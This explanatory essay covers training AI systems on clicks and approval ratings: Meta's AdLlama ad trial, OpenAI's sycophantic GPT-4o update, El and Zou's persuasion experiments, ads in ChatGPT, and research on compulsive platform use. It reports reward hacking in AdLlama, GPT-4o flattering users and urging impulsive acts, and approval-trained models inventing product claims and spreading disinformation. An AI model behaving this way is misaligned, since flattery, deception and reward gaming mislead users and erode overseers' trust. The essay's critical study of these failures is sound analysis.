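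For each pair, the training error is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the actual winner. If text 1 wins, the error is −ln(0.57), or about 0.55. If text 2 wins, it is −ln(0.43), or about 0.85. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average error over all pairs.

The "preferred" text in each pair is the one that a larger share of its own audience clicked. The word is slightly misleading, because each impression showed only one version and nobody had to choose between the two.

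On pairs it hadn't trained on, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jung and An's model of Upworthy headlines scored 86.5%, but they tested it on pairs with clearly different CTRs, and Jiang and colleagues describe no such filter. When CTRs are close, chance often determines which text gets more clicks per impression. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.2%, and each gets 2,000 impressions, the better one will come out ahead only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect model could score no higher than that on such pairs. With 20,000 impressions each, the limit would be about 88%.

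So 57% may be a better result than it looks, though how much better depends on the typical gap in click-through rate and the number of impressions, which the researchers don't report. A weak reward model can also be useful in training, even if it often misjudges close pairs, as long as it steers the language model toward features that tend to get slightly more clicks across hundreds of thousands of ads.

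### Training the writer

Next, the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning. It wrote ad texts, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring texts more likely. The goal was to maximize the average of

reward − β × drift − α × length.

Drift measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. For a single text, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of writing that text to the starting model's. Its average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Length is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. β and α set the size of the two penalties. Here is an invented example with β = 0.1 and α = 0.005.

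| | Text A | Text B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Likelihood compared with the starting model | 20 times | 2 times |
| Drift penalty | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Length | 120 tokens | 60 tokens |
| Length penalty | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Text A has the higher reward, but the training favors B.

The researchers added the length penalty because the model's texts tended to be too long. Even with both penalties, its scores kept rising after it had started to write irrelevant or repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues think the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. They chose which version to keep by using a second reward model trained on different data and asking people to compare a small number of texts, so the choice relied partly on human judgments that weren't in the click log.

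### The ten-week trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 17,217 US advertisers to AdLlama and another 17,632 to the second imitation model. Together, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The researchers counted clicks in Facebook's mobile feed on ads meant to prompt an action, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference |
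| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTR, adjusted for advertisers' characteristics | About 3.1% | About 3.3% | +6.7% (p = 0.0296) |
| CTR, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% (p = 0.0046) |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

The adjustment accounts for factors such as each advertiser's industry, budget and previous CTR. Based on the reported standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.7% gain runs from about 0.7% to 13%. AdLlama probably did increase clicks, since several other statistical models gave similar results, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

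The trial also measured the effect of offering advertisers AdLlama, which isn't quite the same as the effect of its wording. Advertisers with AdLlama made about the same number of ads but used more variations, which suggests they liked what it wrote. More variations also give Facebook more texts to choose from. Suppose the CTRs of different texts for an ad average 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and Facebook always finds the best one. The best of three texts will average about 3.25% and the best of four about 3.31%, even if the fourth is no better written than the rest. Some of the 6.7% increase in CTR could come from this larger choice of texts.

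Some of the extra clicks may also have been taken from other advertisers, because both groups advertised to the same Facebook users. Jeziorski and Segal found strong competition for clicks among search ads. If the same is true of ads in a feed, giving AdLlama to everyone would raise total clicks by less than the trial suggests.

Jiang and colleagues call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report no results for conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that advertisers want. They describe CTR as a proxy for the conversion rate, and say they used it because conversions are rare, which makes the data noisy. But a CTR gain of this size could easily fail to increase conversions. If the share of clicks that led to a purchase fell from 2% to 1.88% as CTR rose from 3.1% to 3.3%, the number of purchases per ad impression would stay about the same.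 Even purchases that follow clicks may have happened without the ad, as eBay discovered.

### What the clicks taught AdLlama

Both ads in each training pair promote the same thing, much as Upworthy's headlines led to the same article. AdLlama therefore learned which wording draws clicks from the Facebook users who see an ad, but could not learn which products people want.

Even that depends on who saw each version. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR directly to the text, since the targeting was identical. But divergent delivery could have given the two texts different audiences. A text would then count as preferred if Facebook had merely shown it to people who click more.

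It is unclear how often this happened. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of unequal audiences in Meta's A/B tests when the two versions had identical settings, but they had very few such tests. Those tests also assigned users to versions at random, whereas the tool that supplied AdLlama's data searches for the most engaging version while the ads run. One text may therefore have received more of its impressions later, from different people.

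Jiang and colleagues mention other limitations. AdLlama learned from one batch of old data, so it couldn't try new styles and learn from the results. Its training also didn't account for whether advertisers would want to use a text, or whether the text kept to a tone they had asked for. The researchers add that a good feed needs variety. Variety matters for clicks too, because Upworthy's style seems to have worked best while it was new, and a phrase that stands out in one ad may not stand out in thousands.

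### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

Users of chat assistants can give more direct feedback. In ChatGPT, they can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after reading a response, whereas someone who clicks an ad hasn't yet seen what it leads to. But thousands of people react to the same ad text, while a chat response usually has one reader. The reader may also rate the response long before finding out whether its advice was good.

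In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, which probably made the problem worse.

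The weight of each signal is important, as an invented example shows. Someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan.

| Response | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs weighted 0.2 | Total with thumbs weighted 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

With a low weight on thumbs, the frank response wins. At any weight above 0.6, flattery wins, although users' ratings haven't changed.

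OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a response that got undeserved approval in training could get it again in the test. AdLlama's trial has a similar limitation, since it used CTR both to train the model and to judge it.

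This account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

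### Training models to win over an audience

To see what training on approval does by itself, someone has to change only that. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did so with simulated audiences. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The training went as follows:

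1. The model wrote two messages from the same product description, biography or article.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and picked one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the message that most of the 20 preferred.
4. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

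After training with text feedback, the models beat their original versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the model and task. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged, again for text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
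| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

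The relative increases sound more dramatic than the rates themselves. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 39.6%, but only from about nine pitches to 13 out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The largest change is harder to dismiss, since Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but Llama's fell on the same task.

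The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic details instead of by personality, misrepresentation and populism still rose. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Real people shared some of the simulated audience's tastes. They compared pairs of product descriptions and picked the trained Llama model's version as more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its success rate with simulated customers. But they didn't buy or receive any of the products, so they couldn't check, for example, whether a watch case was really silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

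Jiang and colleagues don't report how often AdLlama's ads were false or misleading, so their trial can't show whether the same thing happened on Facebook. Advertisers, who know what their products are made of, had to approve every text. They should have caught many invented details, but they had less reason to remove exaggerations that sell.

### Ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now shows ads, so OpenAI collects ad clicks as well as ratings. The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads usually appear below a response, and only adults on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan see them.

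OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, explains that ChatGPT's ad system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". The system considers the current conversation and the ad's text, among other things. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and can ask the system to aim for clicks or conversions. An auction then combines relevance with bids, much as Bing's did. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the system as using a custom language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation.

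OpenAI's published documents suggest that it doesn't train ChatGPT itself on ad clicks, but they don't rule it out. *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers. It also states that clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of the user, though these actions can affect which ads the user sees later if personalization is on. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI trains its models on people's conversations unless they opt out, and doesn't mention ad clicks.

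The separate ad system is more likely to learn from clicks, because it has to predict outcomes. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports that ads have become more relevant "as we learn from feedback", but doesn't say whether this means training a model on clicks, adjusting the system by hand, or both.

Ads could also affect the chat model indirectly. A user can share an ad with ChatGPT and ask about it, and OpenAI could presumably train on that conversation as it does on others. A company that earns money from clicks also has a reason to want longer conversations, which leave more room for ads. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. But its account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among the measures it used to compare models and doesn't define the term, so outsiders can't easily check how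 it keeps that promise.

Clicks on these ads will be as hard to interpret as clicks on eBay's, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a hot sauce wanted one before the ad appeared. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, advertisers may tell OpenAI what she later buys, but that wouldn't show whether the ad caused the purchase.

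## Why people choose what they later regret

Someone who means to watch one video before bed may watch ten. Correcting the log for position, exposure and accidental taps doesn't help, because she noticed every video and chose to keep watching. A platform that counts each video as a sign of interest will recommend more like them, although she wanted nine of them only in the moment. Researchers have measured two causes of this kind of regret. People have trouble stopping, and they use a platform because everyone else does.

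### An impulsive side and a reflective side

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest may eat nearly all the chips while hoping the host will move the bowl, but a host who judges what the guest wants by how much she eats will refill it.

In their model, a user looks at a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one after another. What happens after each item depends on which side of her is in control:

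1. If the item appeals to her impulsive side, which happens with probability p, she goes straight on to the next one.
2. If it doesn't, her reflective side decides. It stays while she is still getting something out of the session and leaves once she has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side wants more with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", and the reflective side still wants more with probability q, which they call its "span". The reflective side also decides whether to open the app. The platform's operator wants to make the user happy but observes only how many items she looks at.

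As a simplified example, suppose a friend's message opens a video inside an app, so a user starts watching before she has decided to. On reflection, each item is worth −0.1 to her, and after each one she impulsively watches another with probability p. The expected number of items, including the first, is 1 / (1 − p). If p is 0.8, she watches five items on average and loses 0.5. If the platform raises p to 0.9, she watches ten on average and loses 1.0, so both engagement and harm double.

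The full model also covers content she wants. Each item has an average value v while she is still interested, and W is the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her and still cost W. This gives

expected items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the part after the point when she would rather have left. Here are some invented cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

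| Content | Items she wants | Items after that | Total items | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Interests her for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Harder to stop (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 0.8, p = 0.95) | 5 | 19 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Either of the first two changes raises the average session from 9 items to 14. One makes her much better off and the other removes most of the benefit, but a platform that measures success by counting items would rate them equally.

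In the last row, she would lose 9 by opening the app, so she doesn't open it. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. If a platform can change only p, raising it increases engagement until the user's net benefit falls to zero, which happens at 15 items with these numbers. Raising p any further drives her away.

Making content harder to stop isn't always bad, because things that appeal to impulse are often also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 3 + 0.8p, and q stays at 0.8. Her net value rises from 10 to 11 when p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to 4.6 when p reaches 0.9. Over the same three values of p, the number of items rises from 5 to 6 to 14.

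Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a viewer who watches a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. Five videos that are each worth 2 more to her than what she would otherwise do give her a net value of 10, while ten that are each worth 0.5 more give her only 5, although she watches twice as many. Maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare when none of the content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable.

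A platform can look for evidence of which situation it is in by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop. The platform can also check whether longer sessions come with fewer visits, or insert a break and see whether people leave. The Netflix autoplay experiment resembled the break test, since turning autoplay off lengthened the pauses between programs.

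Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they don't estimate p or q for any real platform. They assume a user knows how long she is likely to overstay and avoids the app if she expects to be worse off for using it, which would protect her from the worst content. Real people may not foresee how long they'll overstay. The model also assumes that using the app today doesn't change how much she wants to use it tomorrow, but experiments on phone use contradict this.

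### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested separately for habit and self-control problems in *Digital Addiction* (2022). In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook ads. An app on the participants' Android phones measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all six "social media". They revisited the results in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026).

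In an experiment to test for habit, a random group was paid $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group (39%). Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less, because the period of lower use had made them want the apps less.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people were choosing for their future selves. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set one, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they expected to follow their own plans.

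Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that people would use these apps 31% less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The estimate of 31% is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, so it depends heavily on the model. It also includes web browsers, which people use for much more than social media. The participants volunteered for a study of their phone use during the first year of the pandemic. The researchers guided them through setting limits, and fewer participants would probably have used the limits without that guidance. But weighting the sample to resemble the American population raises the estimate, and short videos have become much more common since 2020.

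The harm seems to be modest for most people. Paying people to cut their use raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 unwanted minutes a day, or nearly 17 hours in total, that is less than 30 cents an hour. Across 254 million American users, the cost is about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off having it.

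Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, which weakens the idea that people protect themselves. Someone who makes this mistake will keep opening an app that the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would delete.

### Platforms that users would pay to switch off for everyone

A person with perfect self-control can still regret a platform's existence. She may dislike Instagram but use it because she would dislike being the only one of her friends without it even more. Economists usually measure a platform's value by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. For example, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) asks respondents which cash offers they would accept to deactivate Instagram for a month. If everyone else stays on Instagram, the payment they require includes compensation for being left out.

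Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to remove that disadvantage. In 2023, they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students the offers could be real. A computer would draw one at random, and a student would get it only if her answers showed she would accept it. The table shows the average value that active users placed on keeping the platform. A negative value means they would have paid to get rid of it.

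| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have offered other participants at her university money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants at her university, including her | −$24 | −$6 |

The second row is lower than the first because a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The negative values in the third row are the important result. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate.

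For each user,

value of using the platform = value of its existing − value of being without it while others use it.

Putting the TikTok averages into this formula gives 55 = −24 − (−79). Being the only person to leave would therefore cost the average user $79, so she stays on a platform that makes her $24 worse off. For Instagram, the cost of leaving alone is $53. Given what everyone else is doing, using the app is the right choice for the user, not a failure to follow her plan, so a time limit can't fix this.

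Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted the platforms gone why they stayed. According to their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users gave as their main motive. Students who didn't use the platforms were even keener to see them gone, and about 83% of TikTok non-users would have paid to make that happen.

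These figures may not represent all students, because only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students who already wanted a break may have been more likely to agree. The researchers had also promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students. On average, participants in the Instagram survey thought this about 45% likely, so many didn't expect their answers to matter. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform, which suggests that doubts about the deactivation didn't produce the result.

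The students' direct answers don't fully agree with their choices, either. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, though 60% would have paid for everyone to leave. For Instagram the difference went the other way, with 57% preferring a world without it and 46% willing to pay. The two questions differ, since a student could want everyone on campus off TikTok for four weeks without wanting it to disappear for good.

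Students might also have paid because they dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps and found that people placed a large positive value on them even when everyone would lose them. This rules out a general dislike of apps, but not a dislike of social media companies in particular.

The evidence for both causes is reasonably good, though the exact size of their effects is uncertain. A viewing log can't separate them, because it would show the same 40 minutes on TikTok for someone who enjoyed all of it, someone who meant to leave after ten minutes, and someone who was there only because her friends were.

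### Recommendations that learn from their own effects

Unwanted viewing also affects what a person sees next. A recommender shows her certain items, and engineers use her responses to train the next version. This feedback loop can narrow what the log contains, change what the person likes, or both.

A viewer's click data can narrow to one topic while her tastes stay the same. Suppose she would click 10% of cooking videos and 10% of science videos. The app shows her ten of each, and by chance she clicks two cooking videos and no science videos. She had a 35% chance of clicking none of the ten science videos, even though she likes them. If the app then stops showing her science, it will never collect the clicks that would correct the mistake. A year later, her log will show hundreds of clicks on cooking and none on science.

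In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users with fixed tastes and repeatedly retrained recommenders on those users' choices from earlier recommendations. The users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, and this did not benefit them.

Field evidence supports both halves of this loop. Netflix's experiments show that recommendations change what people play, and Mozilla's experiment on YouTube shows that deleting a video from someone's watch history changes what YouTube recommends. How much the loop narrows a real person's feed over several years is harder to measure, because that would require a comparison group whose recommendations were never based on their behavior.

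A change in the person's tastes would be more serious. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing people than by showing them what they already like. If some people's clicks are easier to predict, the algorithm gains by making others more like them. He suggests that people with extreme political views may be easier to predict. Nobody has to intend this, and the algorithm doesn't need to understand what an opinion is.

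The argument depends on the period over which the algorithm is designed to maximize clicks. Suppose a user is shown a varied feed of 100 items a month and clicks ten. Showing her only outrage would cut this to seven in the first month, but would change her tastes so that she clicked 15 a month after that. An algorithm that maximizes this month's clicks would keep the varied feed. One that maximizes clicks over a year would choose outrage, which would get 172 clicks (7 + 11 × 15) instead of 120 (12 × 10).

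In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. They found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement had an incentive to make those tastes easier to satisfy. They then trained a model on past interactions to predict such changes before a recommender goes live. Penalizing the recommender for moving tastes too far from how they would otherwise have developed reduced the problem while still producing engagement. The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but not how easily a feed can change real people, because the researchers decided in advance how the simulated users' tastes could change.

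Field evidence that feeds change people is more limited. The payments in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had lasting effects, so use affects later use, but this concerns how much people use their phones rather than what they like. Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026) describes a 2014 study in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users and their behavior suggested a slight change in mood, which is much less than a change in taste. The same article quotes a 17-year-old whose feed had filled with posts about prom. She didn't think they had changed how she felt about prom, and she wanted to see something else. In her case, the data seem to have narrowed even though her tastes had not.

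A platform could test for a change in tastes by randomly assigning some people a narrower feed for several months, then showing everyone the same random selection of videos. If the user with the cooking videos still clicked 10% of science videos, only her log would have narrowed, not her tastes. If she now clicked 3%, the feed had probably changed her tastes. Kuaishou's random videos would work for the second step, but the company didn't randomize what people had watched before.

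### Which choices should count

If a person chooses one thing at noon and the opposite at midnight, economists can't infer what is good for her from her choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a cautious rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available, regardless of circumstances such as the time of day or which option is the default.

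Suppose a viewer sets a limit at noon to stop herself watching at 11 p.m., then overrides it that night. The rule doesn't settle whether the extra episode is better for her than sleep, because her two choices conflict. But if she would pick her crime series over a quiz show at both times, then under the rule the series is better for her. We can therefore still use some of what a log reveals about her taste, but the rule doesn't determine how much she should watch.

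To go further, someone has to decide that certain choices don't count as evidence of what people prefer. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if independent evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. This justifies ignoring a click on a misleading thumbnail. It is less helpful when a viewer starts another episode at 11 p.m., knowing what the episode is and how late it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. The participants who paid to keep their time limits would presumably agree. But a plan isn't always wiser than the impulse that breaks it. The viewer's noon plan may also differ from her considered preference, because she may forget how tired she'll be or set the limit she thinks a sensible person would set.

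Critics of limits and bans object that it is paternalistic to override people's choices for their own good. This objection is stronger because people differ. About 42% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' study didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and a strict cap would take away phone time they value. The collective trap is a separate argument for restrictions, because one student's use harms others, much as each driver adds to traffic. But switching TikTok off would still go against the wishes of the 40% of its users who wouldn't pay to have it switched off.

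The usual reply is that platforms already make such decisions. Netflix, for example, has to choose whether the next episode starts when the viewer does nothing. A company that picks the setting that leads to the most viewing favors the viewer's impulses, even if it doesn't mean to. Few people use the time limits that phones and platforms already offer, but this is weak evidence of what people want, partly because the controls are hard to find in menus.

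This reply shows that a default is unavoidable, but not which default is best or that a government would choose better than a company. The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok raise the same question, since the Commission would have to decide what an effective break is. Allcott and colleagues suggest a test based on users' own judgment, calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would choose in advance to have it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws a similar line in Harvard Gazette. He likes algorithms that recommend him books on constitutional law, but objects to those that exploit people's biases or lack of information. He regards this as manipulation because it doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective choice.

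Some designs don't require anyone to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences is right. In the phone experiment, some participants who reached a limit could extend it immediately, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait lets a person reconsider after it has faded, and she can still extend the limit if she wants. Most built-in tools let people override a limit at once. Allcott and colleagues consider the right length of delay an open question.

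Asking people to choose in advance won't always show what they prefer. Most participants in the Netflix autoplay study said they didn't like autoplay, which would count against it by this test. But about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, and they also made that choice in advance, with more experience of watching without autoplay.
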